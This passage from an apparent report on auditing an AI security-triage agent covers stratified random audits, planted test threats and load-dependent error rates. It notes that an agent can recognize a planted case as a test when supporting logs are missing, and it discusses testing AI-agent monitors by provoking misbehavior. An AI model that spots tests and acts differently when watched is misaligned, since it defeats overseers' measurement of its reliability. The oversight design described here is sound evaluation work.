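Operators can reduce the work by auditing more of the closures that are most likely to be wrong. Candidates include low-confidence verdicts, alerts that a monitor rated as severe and, judging by ALERT-BENCH, closures after searches that found nothing. Suppose that 470 of the 9,400 closures fall into these categories and include 8 of the 10 missed threats. If the operator audits 1 in 10 of these and 1 in 200 of the others, that comes to about 92 audits a day, or four shifts. These audits would find an average of about 0.8 missed threats a day, eight times as many as the same number of audits spread evenly across all closures.

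To estimate the total, the operator counts each threat found in the first group as 10 missed threats and each one found in the second as 200. The operator can't skip the second group, even if it looks unproductive, because it is the only protection against a kind of attack that nobody thought to check for and whose alerts the agent closes confidently.

### Planted threats

Planting known threats in the queue is a more efficient way to measure the false-negative rate, because every planted case provides information. If the agent escalates all of 59 independent planted threats, its false-negative rate on threats of that kind is probably below 5%, since an agent that closed 5% of them would escalate all 59 only about 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 planted threats, all escalated. If the agent closes around 10%, about 140 planted threats are enough to measure the rate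 to within five percentage points.

The planted cases have to differ from each other, because 59 copies of one password attack would test only one judgment. Each case also needs supporting records in the logs. Without them, the agent will search, find nothing, and either close the case or recognize it as a test. Someone outside the analysts' team should keep the list of planted cases, so they can quickly correct anyone who mistakes a test for an emergency.

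Developers who monitor AI agents can test their monitors by having staff deliberately provoke misbehavior. OpenAI's moderate alerts included many such tests, but calculating the monitor's miss rate requires the number of tests staff ran as well as the number the monitor caught.

An operator can test whether an agent gets worse under load by planting equivalent threats on quiet and busy days and comparing the results. As calculated earlier, detecting a rise in the false-negative rate from 5% to 9% takes roughly 600 separate threats at each alert volume. A large team planting ten a day could reach that number in a few months. Recording the number of alerts in the queue, the length of the evidence and the number of searches for each case would help identify the cause of any rise.

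Neither method can replace the other. Planted threats cover only attacks that somebody thought of, while random audits sample whatever the agent actually closed. But auditors have to look through about 940 benign closures for every missed threat, and they may stop expecting to find one. Mixing some planted threats into the audit sample would measure how many the auditors miss. If they recognize only 85%, the low end of the human standard in *SIR-Bench*, the audit needs about 3,300 closures instead of 2,800.
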